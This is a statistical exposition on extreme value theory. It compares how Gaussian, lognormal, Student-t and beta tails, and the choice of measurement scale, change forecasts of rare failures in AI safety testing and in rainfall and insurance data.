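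That last step also makes convergence slow. If s were a fixed positive number, e^(sG) would have the distribution function exp(−x^(−1/s)), which is a Fréchet law with ξ = s. The lognormal maximum has a Gumbel limit instead only because s = σ/z_n shrinks as n grows. For σ = 1, s falls only from 0.32 at a thousand scores to 0.21 at a million and 0.17 at a billion.

### The Student-t

The Student-t distribution describes a Gaussian quantity divided by an independent estimate of its own standard deviation. With ν degrees of freedom its density is proportional to (1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν + 1)/2). Far out the 1 inside the bracket stops mattering, and the density behaves like a constant times x^(−ν − 1). Integrating gives

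S(x) ≈ C·x^(−ν), with C = Γ((ν + 1)/2)·ν^(ν/2 − 1)/(√π·Γ(ν/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. Then x·f(x)/S(x) tends to ν, von Mises's Fréchet condition holds with α = ν, and ξ = 1/ν.

No shift is necessary. The scale is (Cn)^(1/ν), the level x at which C·n·x^(−ν) equals 1. The maximum divided by this scale has the limiting distribution exp(−x^(−ν)) for x > 0.

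For ν = 4, C is 3 and the scale is (3n)^(1/4), which is 7.40 for a thousand scores and 41.62 for a million. The exact one-in-n levels are 7.17 and 41.58, and they can be checked by hand using the exact survival function, (1 − s)²(2 + s)/4 with s = x/√(x² + 4). For ν = 1, the distribution is Cauchy, with C = 1/π and ξ = 1, so one score in a million exceeds 318,000.

Convergence is much faster for the Student-t than for the Gaussian. A theorem of Falk and Marohn relates the error of the limiting law to how quickly the ratio in von Mises's condition, x·f(x)/S(x), approaches its limit. For the Student-t, the difference between this ratio and its limit ν shrinks like 1/x², and for ν = 4 the theorem then bounds the error by a constant times n^(−1/2). Going from a thousand scores to a billion cuts that bound by a factor of 1,000, while the Gaussian's 1/log n falls by a factor of three.

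### The beta

A beta score lies between 0 and 1 and has a density proportional to x^(a − 1)·(1 − x)^(b − 1), with a and b positive. Close to 1 the first factor is nearly 1, so only the second affects the shape of the tail:

S(x) ≈ K·(1 − x)^b, with K = Γ(a + b)/(Γ(a)·Γ(b + 1)).

Hence (1 − x)·f(x)/S(x) tends to b, which is von Mises's reversed Weibull condition with α = b, and ξ = −1/b. The natural shift is the endpoint, 1, and the natural scale is (Kn)^(−1/b), roughly the distance to the endpoint from the level that a score exceeds with probability 1/n. Smith and Weissman reach the same result through the minima of beta scores. If X is a beta score with parameters a and b, then 1 − X is a beta score with parameters b and a, so the corresponding index for minima is a.

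The parameter b determines how crowded the scores are just below 1. At b = 1 the density at 1 is positive and finite, and ξ = −1, as for the uniform distribution. For b above 1 the density falls to zero at 1, and ξ approaches zero as b grows. For b below 1 the density is infinite at 1. With a = 1 and b = 1/2, S(x) = √(1 − x), so ξ = −2 and the level exceeded by one score in a thousand is 0.999999.

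For a = 1 the approximation is exact, with S(x) = (1 − x)^b, r(x) = (1 − x)/b, and r′ = −1/b at every score. Other values of a multiply the tail by K, which changes the scale. If b = 5, raising a from 1 to 2 changes S(x) from (1 − x)^5 to (1 − x)^5·(1 + 5x), and K from 1 to 6. The one-in-a-million score moves from 0.063 to 0.044 below the ceiling. The shape hardly changes even before the limit, since r′ at that level is −0.203 instead of −0.2.

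The table below lists the constants for all four distributions. In each row, the maximum minus the shift, divided by the scale, converges to the law in the last column.

| Distribution of one score | ξ | Shift | Scale | Limiting law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 0 | z_n | 1/z_n | exp(−e^(−x)) |
| Lognormal, e^(σZ) | 0 | e^(σz_n) | σ·e^(σz_n)/z_n | exp(−e^(−x)) |
| Student-t, ν degrees of freedom | 1/ν | 0 | (Cn)^(1/ν) | exp(−x^(−ν)), x > 0 |
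| Beta, parameters a and b | −1/b | 1 | (Kn)^(−1/b) | exp(−(−x)^b), x < 0 |

### How the one-in-n levels grow

The next table gives Q(n) for one example of each distribution, at a thousand, a million and a billion scores. Its last two columns compare the rise from a million to a billion with the rise from a thousand to a million. Oliveira's quantile condition implies that the ratio of such successive rises tends to 1000^ξ.

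| Distribution | Q(10³) | Q(10⁶) | Q(10⁹) | Second rise ÷ first | Limit, 1000^ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 3.09 | 4.75 | 6.00 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 22.0 | 116 | 403 | 3.05 | 1 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 7.17 | 41.6 | 234 | 5.59 | 5.62 |
| Beta, a = 1, b = 5 | 0.749 | 0.937 | 0.984 | 0.251 | 0.251 |

The Student-t and beta distributions have already reached their theoretical limits. The Gaussian and lognormal have not yet reached their common limit of 1, and they lie on opposite sides of it. The rises in the Gaussian level are shrinking, as they would for a score with an upper bound, while the rises in the lognormal level are tripling, as they would for a power tail with ξ = 0.16.

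The lognormal levels are higher than the Student-t levels throughout the table, although the lognormal has the lighter tail. The Student-t survival function becomes the larger of the two only at levels beyond those in the table. The comparison also depends on units, since multiplying the Student-t score by ten would make its levels higher than the lognormal ones without changing its domain.

### The local shape

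The value of r′ at a finite score, the local shape, explains these departures. The table gives it at the same three levels.

| Distribution | Limit ξ | r′ at Q(10³) | r′ at Q(10⁶) | r′ at Q(10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 0 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Beta, a = 1, b = 5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

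The Gaussian can thus look like a weak case of the reversed Weibull domain and the lognormal like a clear case of the Fréchet, although both belong to the Gumbel domain. Distributions from different domains can also look alike. At the one-in-a-thousand level, the lognormal has a local shape of 0.21 and the Student-t 0.23, and telling them apart would take a very large sample.

More data does not help with the lognormal, because with σ = 1 its local shape falls to 0.05 only at roughly the one-in-10^79 level.

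In 1928, Fisher and Tippett proved that Gaussian maxima converge to the Gumbel law. According to *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019), they also observed that a law with negative ξ fits better at any finite sample size. Statisticians call such a fit a penultimate approximation. It keeps the shift and scale but replaces the limiting shape with r′(Q(n)). Smith and Weissman report a proof by Cohen that, for the Gaussian, this reduces the error from order 1/log n to order 1/(log n)².

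The same substitution works for scores above a threshold u. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) describes Smith's 1987 result that using r′(u) instead of ξ brings the approximate distribution of the excesses closer to the true one, as measured by the Hellinger distance.

To see how much this matters, suppose that someone knows the level Q and the reciprocal hazard r at one in a million, and wants the one-in-a-billion level. If the shape stayed at some value ξ in between, the answer would be

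Q + r·(1000^ξ − 1)/ξ,

or Q + r·log 1000 when ξ = 0.

| Distribution | True Q(10⁹) | Estimate with ξ = 0 | Estimate with the local shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 6.00 | 6.15 | 5.98 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 403 | 278 | 415 |

The estimate with ξ = 0 uses the correct domain in both cases but is less accurate than the estimate with the local shape. For the lognormal, it is almost a third too low, while the estimate with the local shape is 3% too high.

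But the local shape describes the tail only near the level where it is calculated. For the Gaussian it is negative, and holding it fixed would imply a maximum score of Q − r/r′. At the one-in-a-thousand level this maximum is 6.7, but about one Gaussian score in a hundred billion is higher. A forecast from a thousand test scores to a trillion deployed ones would therefore rule out scores above 6.7, when about ten should be expected. For the lognormal, holding the positive local shape fixed overestimates the probability of very high scores, because the true tail becomes lighter relative to any power as x grows.

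For a lognormal, the size of σ matters as much as the choice of distribution. The formula r′(x) = σ·r_G(z) + r_G′(z) gives a local shape of 0.202σ − 0.039 at one in a million. For σ = 2 this is 0.36, which means a heavier tail at that point than the Student-t with ν = 4. The local shape falls to zero at σ = 0.195 and to −0.02 at σ = 0.1, where the spread is so small that the lognormal is nearly Gaussian. The limiting shape is zero in all these cases.

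A larger family in the Gumbel domain divides in the same way. *On the penultimate tail behavior of Weibull-type models* (2011) studies distributions whose survival function is the exponential of −x^(1/θ), up to a slowly varying factor in the exponent. Under smoothness conditions on that factor, they all satisfy von Mises's Gumbel condition, but at finite levels they behave like distributions in the Fréchet domain if θ is above 1 and like those in the reversed Weibull domain if θ is below 1. The Gaussian has θ = 1/2, so it behaves like the reversed Weibull case. The lognormal is outside the family because its exponent grows like (log x)², which is slower than any positive power of x.

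Smith and Weissman recommend fitting all three parameters and estimating the shape from the data, even where the theoretical limit is Gumbel. They attribute the Gumbel law's virtual disappearance from applied work on extremes to results like these.

### Large ν and large b

As ν grows, the Student-t density converges at each fixed x to the Gaussian density, since (1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν + 1)/2) tends to e^(−x²/2). Its ξ = 1/ν also tends to zero, the Gaussian value. For any finite ν the tail is still a power law, but the density is close to that power law only where x² is well above ν.

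The Student-t distribution with ν = 30 belongs to the Fréchet domain, and its local shape has a limit of 0.03. At the one-in-a-thousand level, which is 3.39 and close to the Gaussian's 3.09, the local shape is −0.04, so even its sign is wrong. At the one-in-a-million level, 5.87, it has risen only to 0.01.

The beta distribution's extreme value index, −1/b, approaches the Gumbel value of zero from below as b grows. If a stays fixed while b grows, the score multiplied by b approaches a gamma distribution, which de Haan places in the Gumbel domain. When a = 1, this gamma distribution is the exponential, and the survival function (1 − y/b)^b tends to e^(−y). If a and b stay equal as they grow, the shifted and rescaled score approaches a Gaussian.

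In either case the distribution keeps its upper endpoint, but even very rare scores fall far below it. With a = 1 and b = 100, ξ is −0.01 and the upper endpoint is 1, but the score exceeded with probability one in a billion is 0.187. Multiplied by 100, this is 18.7, compared with 20.7 for a standard exponential distribution.

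## Does the domain stay the same when a logit is turned into a probability?

The domain does not always stay the same, and for some logits the probability belongs to no domain at all. Exponentiating a Gaussian score gives a lognormal one, and both are in the Gumbel domain. Exponentiating an exponential score gives a Pareto one, which is in the Fréchet domain. The logistic function, which turns logits into probabilities, also changes the domain for some distributions and not others, depending on how the logit's reciprocal hazard r(x) behaves at large x.

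### How a change of scale changes r′

Let Y = h(X), where h is increasing and has two derivatives. Y exceeds h(x) exactly when X exceeds x, so the survival function of Y at h(x) is S(x). The density of Y at that point is f(x)/h′(x), because h stretches a short interval around x by a factor h′(x). The reciprocal hazard of Y is therefore r(x)·h′(x). To differentiate it with respect to h(x), differentiate with respect to x and divide by h′(x):

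new r′ = r′(x) + r(x)·h″(x)/h′(x).

In *Accounting for Choice of Measurement Scale in Extreme Value Modeling* (2010), Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan derive this formula for power transformations and note that the argument works for any monotonic transformation. If h is a straight line, h″ is zero and the shape stays the same. The local shape rises if h curves upward and falls if h curves downward.

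For h(x) = e^x, the ratio h″/h′ is 1. An exponential score with rate λ has r = 1/λ and r′ = 0, so the new r′ is 1/λ, the correct value for a Pareto score with survival function x^(−λ). A Gaussian score σZ has reciprocal hazard σ·r_G, so the rule gives r_G′ + σ·r_G, which is the lognormal formula from the previous section.

For h(x) = log x, the ratio is −1/x. A Pareto score has r = x/α and r′ = 1/α, so the two terms cancel and the new r′ is zero. More generally, *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) states that the logarithm of any score in the Fréchet domain is in the Gumbel domain. This is because multiplying a score by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, so a power tail x^(−α) becomes an exponential tail with rate α.

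Exponentiating a Pareto score produces a log-Pareto score, like the earlier example S(x) = 1/log x. For this score, r′ + r = (1 + x)/α, which grows without limit. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) also places log-Pareto scores outside the domains of attraction of the three limiting laws.

Raising a score to a power c > 0 can change its shape ξ but not its domain. If h(x) = x^c, then h″/h′ = (c − 1)/x. In the Fréchet domain, r(x)/x tends to ξ, so the new shape is cξ. In the other two domains, r(x)/x tends to zero for scores with a positive upper endpoint, so ξ does not change. The logistic function can move a score out of the Gumbel domain because its ratio h″/h′ does not shrink as x grows.

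### From logit to probability

The logistic function is p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Its first derivative is p(1 − p) and its second is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so

h″/h′ = 1 − 2p → −1 as x → ∞.

For a logit with no upper limit, the shape parameter of the probability is therefore the limit of r′ − r, if that limit exists.

A Gaussian logit has r → 0 and r′ → 0, whatever its mean and standard deviation. The resulting probability therefore has ξ = 0 and belongs to the Gumbel domain, although it cannot exceed 1.

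If the logit has an exponential tail with rate λ, then r → 1/λ and r′ → 0, so the probability is in the reversed Weibull domain with ξ = −1/λ. The simplest case is a standard logistic logit, with S(x) = 1/(1 + e^x). Its tail has rate 1, and the probability is exactly uniform between 0 and 1.

The identity 1/(1 − p) = 1 + e^x confirms both results without using densities. By Gnedenko's condition, a probability with endpoint 1 is in the reversed Weibull domain exactly when 1/(1 − p) is in the Fréchet domain, which here means that e^X has a power tail. It does when the logit has an exponential tail, but not when the logit is Gaussian, because e^X is then lognormal.

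Lognormal and Student-t logits have tails so heavy that r grows without limit. Adding a fixed amount y to a high logit then hardly changes the probability of exceeding it, since S(x + y)/S(x) → 1. *Iterated Random Functions and Slowly Varying Tails* (2014) calls such distributions long-tailed and notes that S(log x) varies slowly. Halving a high probability's distance from 1 adds about log 2 to its logit, so the survival function stays almost unchanged. In the reversed Weibull domain, halving that distance would multiply S by 2^(−α), with α positive.

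The Gumbel domain is impossible too. Nearly all probabilities above a high threshold t are far closer to 1 than t is, so their mean excess m(t) is almost 1 − t. Moving up from t by m(t)/2 therefore goes about halfway to 1 and hardly changes S, but de Haan's condition requires S to fall to e^(−1/2), or 61%, of its value at t. The Fréchet domain requires an infinite endpoint, so the probability belongs to no domain of attraction.

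| Logit | ξ of the logit | r(x) near the logit's endpoint | ξ of the probability | Domain of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded above by ω, with S like (ω − x)^b | −1/b | tends to 0 | −1/b | reversed Weibull, endpoint below 1 |
| Gaussian | 0 | tends to 0 | 0 | Gumbel, endpoint 1 |
| Exponential tail with rate λ | 0 | tends to 1/λ | −1/λ | reversed Weibull, endpoint 1 |
| Lognormal | 0 | grows without limit | none | none |
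| Student-t, ν degrees of freedom | 1/ν | grows without limit | none | none |

The Gaussian, exponential-tailed and lognormal logits are all in the Gumbel domain, but turning them into probabilities gives three different results. So the domain of a logit does not determine the domain of its probability.

A tester can still forecast extreme values of a probability that belongs to no domain of attraction by extrapolating the logit and converting the threshold to the logit scale. If the logit follows a Student-t distribution with ν = 4, for example, the probability exceeded one time in a thousand is 0.0008 below 1, and the one exceeded one time in a million is about 10^(−18) below 1. No rescaling of the probabilities can handle a gap that shrinks this fast, but the corresponding logits only rise from 7.2 to 41.6.

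### Bounded scores outside the reversed Weibull domain

Like the earlier example S(x) = e^(1/x), the probability from a Gaussian logit has a ceiling but is not in the reversed Weibull domain. Smith and Weissman make the same point with the smallest of many lognormal scores, which has a floor at zero but a Gumbel limit. Their case is nearly the same as the Gaussian logit because, when the logit X is high, the gap 1 − p is close to e^(−X), which is lognormal.

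Fraga Alves and Neves (2013), in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*, study the bounded distributions in the Gumbel domain as a class. They were motivated partly by athletics records, where an earlier analysis gave no ultimate record for some events because the estimated ξ was near zero. Their main example is the family S(x) = exp(−(ω − x)^(−β)), with β > 0, which includes e^(1/x).

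A probability has this kind of tail, with β = 1, if its odds p/(1 − p) follow a standard exponential distribution. The one-in-n odds are then log n, so the one-in-a-million probability is 0.933 and the one-in-a-billion probability is 0.954. For a uniform probability, the corresponding values are a millionth and a billionth below 1. Both distributions have a ceiling of 1, but scores with exponential odds approach it so slowly that the ceiling hardly matters.

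### The same logit at different levels

The limit h″/h′ → −1 describes only probabilities close to 1. When p is below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2p is positive, and the logistic function makes the tail look heavier. For very small p, the logistic function is practically the exponential function.

Most queries in a safety test have small elicitation probabilities, so this matters. Suppose that the logit is Gaussian with mean −10 and standard deviation 2:

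| Level | Logit | p | r′ of the logit | r′ of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | −3.82 | 0.021 | −0.08 | 0.49 |
| One in a million | −0.49 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| One in a billion | 2.00 | 0.88 | −0.03 | −0.27 |

The probability is in the Gumbel domain, but locally it resembles a member of the Fréchet domain at one in a thousand and a member of the reversed Weibull domain at one in a billion. Extrapolating from the first row with the shape fixed at 0.49 would give a one-in-a-million probability of 0.73 instead of 0.38, and a one-in-a-billion probability of 21. The local shape of the logit changes much less over the same range, so the logit is the better scale for extrapolation here. If the odds p/(1 − p) had an exponential tail, they would be better still, because their r′ would be zero throughout.

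### The elicitation score ψ

Jones and colleagues extrapolate ψ = −log(−log p). Solving for p gives p = exp(−e^(−ψ)), which is the Gumbel distribution function. The scores need not follow a Gumbel distribution, because p can still have any distribution across queries.

For this function h″/h′ = e^(−ψ) − 1, which tends to −1 as ψ grows, as it does for the logistic function. Near p = 1, −log p is approximately 1 − p, so ψ and the logit almost coincide. The table of logits and probabilities therefore also holds for ψ.

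Suppose that p has a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Near the ceiling its survival function is K(1 − p)^b, and 1 − p is close to e^(−ψ). Hence

P(score above ψ) ≈ K·e^(−bψ).

On the ψ scale the tail is exponential with rate b, and a plot of log S against ψ approaches a straight line with slope −b. Conversely, if the plot is exactly straight with slope −b, then the probability that a query's p exceeds a given value p is K(−log p)^b, which is close to K(1 − p)^b near p = 1, so p has a beta-like tail. Assuming that ψ has an exponential tail, and hence a Gumbel limit, is therefore the same as assuming that p is in the reversed Weibull domain with ξ = −1/b.

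Setting K(−log p)^b equal to 1/n gives the one-in-n level:

−log p = (Kn)^(−1/b).

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor, 10^(−1/b). This is the power law that Jones and colleagues fit to their highest scores.

A straight line for log S requires r to approach a positive constant, which is a stronger assumption than a Gumbel limit for ψ. The Gumbel condition makes log S nearly straight only over a few multiples of r(t), with slope −1/r(t), and the slope can keep changing as t rises. This contradicts Jones and colleagues' argument that any score whose maximum tends to a Gumbel law inherits that law's exponential tail. For example, the maximum of a Gaussian ψ, the alternative they compare with their method, has a Gumbel limit, but the slope of log S, per standard deviation, steepens from −3.4 at a tail probability of one in a thousand to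 −4.9 at one in a million.

### One pair of measurements on several scales

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−20), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−10). Repeated sampling could never measure probabilities this small, but a tester can use the model's token probabilities to compute them for one specific output. What elicitation probability does one query in 10,000 reach or exceed?

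When the number of queries grows tenfold, −log p falls from 46.1 to 23.0. If ψ follows a straight line, another tenfold increase halves −log p again, to 11.5, so p = 10^(−5). A straight line in log p instead repeats the rise from 10^(−20) to 10^(−10) and reaches p = 1. If log p is Gaussian across queries, its levels follow the Gaussian quantiles 2.326, 3.090 and 3.719. The base-10 logarithm of p then rises by 10·(3.719 − 3.090)/(3.090 − 2.326) = 8.2, from −10 to −1.8, and p is about 0.017. The logit is almost equal to log p for such small probabilities, so a straight line in the logit reaches 0, where p = 0.5.

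| Assumption | One-in-10,000 probability | How often p exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in ψ | 0.00001 | one query in 113 million |
| Gaussian log p | 0.017 | one query in 15,700 |
| Straight line in the logit | 0.5 | one query in 10,000 |
| Straight line in log p | 1 | one query in 9,300 |

Each row fits both measurements exactly, and the quantity extrapolated in each is in the Gumbel domain. The assumption that the tail is Gumbel is therefore incomplete without the scale on which the quantity is measured.

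The upper limit of 1 on probabilities rules out some of the choices, but only for queries rarer than one in 10,000. Beyond that point, a straight line in log p gives probabilities above 1, and the Gaussian does so beyond about one in 17,000. The logit and ψ always give valid probabilities, and the two scales are almost the same near p = 1. Their estimates for the one-in-10,000 query still differ by a factor of 50,000, because the measurements come from very small probabilities, where the scales are very different.

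### Choosing the scale

Extreme value theory describes the tail of a chosen variable but provides no rule for choosing it. Jones and colleagues motivate ψ by an analogy with scaling laws for training, in which the logarithm of a model's average loss changes roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the desired text. They treat drawing more queries as a form of optimisation, so the logarithm of −log p for the best query should change linearly with log n. This analogy is a reason to try ψ rather than a derivation of it, and measurements can then support or contradict the choice.

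Engineers have the same difficulty with measured quantities. Wadsworth and colleagues consider the significant height of waves in the North Sea, defined as four times the standard deviation of the sea surface's displacement from its mean level. The drag force on a fixed offshore structure is proportional to the square of this height, so an engineer could reasonably analyse either the height or its square. They fitted weekly maxima both ways and converted the second forecast back to metres:

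| Variable analysed | Estimated ξ (95% interval) | Height expected once in 100 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Height | −0.12 (−0.17 to −0.06) | 14.66 m (13.63 to 16.35) |
| Height squared | 0.11 (0.04 to 0.19) | 16.27 m (14.51 to 18.92) |

The first analysis implies a maximum wave height, and the second implies that there is none. Both signs are statistically significant, but they cannot both hold for the limiting ξ, because squaring a positive score never makes a negative ξ positive. The estimates make sense as local shapes. Squaring adds r(x)/x to r′, and the 0.23 difference between the estimates agrees with the slope that Wadsworth and colleagues found when they varied the power.

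Their remedy is to estimate the measurement scale together with the tail. They replace the score x with (x^c − 1)/c, a Box–Cox transformation, which becomes log x at c = 0. They treat c as a fourth parameter alongside the location, scale and shape, and average the forecast over the values of c that are plausible given the data. Reeve, Randell and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty due to choice of measurement scale in extreme value modelling*, later applied the method to storm waves at 816 North Sea locations.

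Wadsworth and colleagues also tested it on 100,000 simulated scores from the positive half of a Gaussian. In theory, squaring should work best for these scores, because it reduces the error of the limiting law from order 1/log n to order 1/(log n)². The estimates of c from the maxima of blocks of 100 scores did peak just below 2. The usual three-parameter model gave biased forecasts, and in two of three analyses its 95% intervals were far from the true levels. The four-parameter model's intervals contained the true levels in all three, partly because its forecasts were less biased and partly because the intervals were wider.

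The method can be adapted to elicitation probabilities by transforming 1/(−log p), which is positive and increases with p. Both scales belong to the resulting family, since c = 0 gives ψ and c = −1 gives log p plus 1. In the example above, a straight line at c = −1/2 puts the one-in-10,000 probability at 0.0004, between the 0.00001 from ψ and the 1 from log p. For negative c, Wadsworth and colleagues also require the fitted tail to have an endpoint no higher than −1/c. At c = −1, log p therefore cannot exceed zero, which excludes the straight line in log p.

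The data may contain little information about c, however. In the simulations, the 1,000 largest scores gave much less precise estimates of c than the 8,066 scores above a lower threshold. Far enough into the tail, the limiting law fits about equally well on any of these power scales. Lowering the threshold adds information about c, but the added information comes from queries less like the rare ones being forecast. Wadsworth and colleagues advise against fixing c at its best estimate when other values remain plausible, because the forecast would look more precise than it is.

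## How much does the assumed tail change the forecast number of failures?

The same test results can lead to a forecast of no failures or of many thousands, depending on the tail assumed beyond them. The difference between forecasts grows quickly with the distance between the test scores and the failure threshold, and knowing the domain of attraction removes only part of that difference.

### Five tails that agree up to one in a thousand

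Suppose one query in 100 scores above 2.326 and one in 1,000 scores above 3.090, as with a standard Gaussian. A query fails if its score is above 6, and the system will receive a billion queries.

An exponential, a beta with a = 1 and b = 5, and a Student-t with ν = 4 can also match the same two levels after a shift and a change of scale. A lognormal score e^(μ + σZ) matches them with μ = −0.020 and σ = 0.372.

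In the exponential forecast, S falls to a tenth each time the score rises by 3.090 − 2.326 = 0.764. The threshold of 6 is 2.910 above the one-in-1,000 level, or 3.81 such steps, so S(6) is 10^(−6.81) and we expect 155 failures. In the beta forecast, each tenfold fall in S multiplies the distance to the endpoint by 10^(−1/5), or 0.631. The score rises by 0.764 between the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels, so the distance at the one-in-100 level must be 2.07. This puts the endpoint at 4.40, which is below the threshold, so the beta forecast is zero failures.

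| Distribution | Domain | Q(10⁴) | Q(10⁹) | Expected scores above 6 in 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, a = 1, b = 5 | reversed Weibull | 3.57 | 4.31 | 0 |
| Gaussian | Gumbel | 3.72 | 6.00 | 1 |
| Exponential | Gumbel | 3.85 | 7.67 | 155 |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.372 | Gumbel | 3.90 | 9.11 | about 540 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | Fréchet | 4.40 | 53.7 | about 17,600 |

The five levels are still fairly close together at one in 10,000 but very far apart by one in a billion. A test of 10,000 queries would produce only about ten scores above 3.090 to use in telling the distributions apart.

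The Gaussian, the exponential and the lognormal are all in the Gumbel domain, yet their forecasts differ by a factor of more than 500. The range is wider if we also let the lognormal have a shift, because many values of σ can then match the two levels. With σ = 1 the forecast is about 13,300 failures, and with σ = 2 it is about 78,000, more than four times the Student-t figure. A score in the Gumbel domain can therefore produce more failures than one in the Fréchet domain, at a threshold that matters in practice.

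The five distributions differ in the middle. The median is 0 for the Gaussian and 1.5 for the Student-t, so a tester who believed that a single formula described every score could rule out some of the distributions. But real scores could have the middle of one distribution and the tail of another.

### The count formula

The generalised Pareto approximation is the usual name for the earlier method of extrapolating from a level t inside the test data. It puts the expected number of failures at about

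n·S(t)·(1 + ξ(u − t)/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β is the scale of the excesses over t. At ξ = 0 the last factor is e^(−(u − t)/β). If ξ is negative and the bracket is zero or less, u is at or beyond the upper endpoint and the count is zero.

Suppose u is ten scale units above t, and that S(t) = 10^(−3) and n = 10⁹, so a million deployment queries score above t.

| ξ | Fraction of scores above t that exceed u | Expected failures |
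|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 0.00000095 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.000045 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 0.00098 | 977 |
| 0.2 | 0.0041 | 4,115 |

The distance to the threshold in scale units is k = (u − t)/β. When ξk is small, the logarithm of the last factor is about −k + ξk²/2, so an error of δ in ξ multiplies the count by about e^(δk²/2). Near ξ = 0, an error of 0.01 changes the count by about 2% if the threshold is two scale units away, by 60% at ten units, and by a factor of almost six at twenty. Errors in β matter less, but overestimating β by 10% still multiplies the count by 2.5 at ten units with ξ = 0. An error in S(t) only changes the count proportionally.

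The errors are also lopsided. If ξ is equally likely to be −0.1 or 0.1, the average count is 488, more than ten times the 45 we get by using the average ξ of 0. Ignoring uncertainty about ξ usually makes a forecast too low.

In *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, McNeil (1997) applied the formula to 2,156 Danish fire insurance losses of more than a million kroner each. With t at ten million kroner, he estimated ξ as 0.50 and the one-in-10,000 loss as 306 million. With t at four million, the estimates were 0.72 and 770 million. Under the second fit, a loss of 306 million happens 3.6 times in 10,000 fires instead of once. Distributions fitted to all the losses differed more, with a one-in-10,000 loss of 239 million for a lognormal and 1,453 million for a Pareto. The data are not enough to choose between these forecasts, because a sample of 2,156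 probably contains no loss that rare.

### When the formula has perfect inputs

The assumed shape changes the forecast even without measurement error. Suppose the scores are Gaussian and a tester knows S(t) and the scale exactly at t = 3.090. The scale is the reciprocal hazard, r(t) = 0.297, so the threshold of 6 is 9.8 scale units above t. The limiting shape, ξ = 0, gives a forecast of 56 failures, and the local shape, r′(t) = −0.082, gives 0.002. The correct number is 1. The formula gives that number only when ξ is about −0.053, and the tester can't identify that value from measurements at t.

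de Valk (2013), in *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles*, explains why a larger test does not cure this. Membership of a domain guarantees that the formula works when the ratio S(t)/S(u) stays fixed while t rises. Forecasts for rare events usually go much further. Going from one in a thousand to one in a billion means going from one in n to one in n³, and the ratio S(t)/S(u) is then n², which grows with n.

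For Gaussian scores and large n, Q(n) is about √(2 log n) and the scale is about 1/√(2 log n). The formula with ξ = 0 adds the scale times log(n³/n), or 2 log n, to Q(n). This increase equals √(2 log n), so the formula predicts that Q(n³) is twice Q(n). The true value is about √(6 log n), or 1.73 times Q(n), so the predicted rise is 37% too large however large n is. The error in frequency grows with the size of the test. The formula predicts that one score in n³ will exceed 2Q(n), but only about one in n⁴ does, ignoring factors that vary more slowly.

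De Valk shows that in the Gumbel domain this kind of error can vanish only if Q is almost linear in log n over such long ranges. The exponential meets that condition, but the Gaussian and lognormal do not. The formula does better when ξ is positive, but only in the sense that the error in log Q becomes small compared with the rise in log Q.

His alternative is to assume a regular relationship between log Q(n) and log n, instead of between Q(n) and n. This covers Gaussian, exponential, lognormal and power tails in one family, but excludes the reversed Weibull domain. In the simplest case, Q(n) is proportional to a power of log n, which gives an ordinary Weibull distribution. Matching the two levels at 2.326 and 3.090 gives k = 1.43 and a forecast of 18 failures above 6, between the Gaussian's 1 and the exponential's 155. The wider family has a weaker guarantee, which is only that the relative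 error in log S is small. At S = 10^(−9), a 5% error in log S changes the count by a factor of 2.8.

The best method for a score is not always the one designed for its domain. According to *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error*, an estimator that assumes a power tail can be more accurate in parts of the Gumbel domain than one that assumes an exponential tail. For example, the lognormal with σ = 1 has one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels of 10.2 and 22.0. An exponential tail through these two levels gives a one-in-10,000 level of 33.7, and a power tail gives 47.2. The true level is 41.2, slightly closer to the power-tail estimate.

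### The Venezuelan rainfall of 1999

Hydrologists have long assumed ξ = 0 when forecasting extreme rainfall and floods. In December 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell in one day on the coast of Venezuela. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, report that this was almost three times the previous recorded maximum and caused an estimated 30,000 deaths. Earlier forecasts had given no particular cause for concern.

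*A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) compares several analyses of the rainfall records from Maiquetia International Airport, which begin in 1951. Each analysis uses only data from before the disaster to estimate the disaster's return period, the average number of years between events at least as large.

| Analysis of the earlier data | Return period of the 1999 rainfall |
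|---|---|
| Annual maxima, ξ fixed at 0, best-fitting parameters | 17,600,000 years |
| Annual maxima, ξ estimated, best-fitting parameters | 4,280 years |
| Annual maxima, ξ estimated, averaged over plausible parameters | 660 years |
| Daily rainfall, no seasons, averaged over plausible parameters | 260 years |
| Daily rainfall, two seasons, averaged over plausible parameters | about 130 years |

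Estimating ξ instead of fixing it at zero reduces the return period by a factor of about 4,100, far more than any later step. The Bayesian averaging step weights the forecasts from different parameter values by how plausible those values are given the data. It shortens the return period for the same reason that averaging over ξ raised the failure count from 45 to 488. With all the changes, Coles and Pericchi estimate a chance of around one in three that such a day occurs within 50 years.

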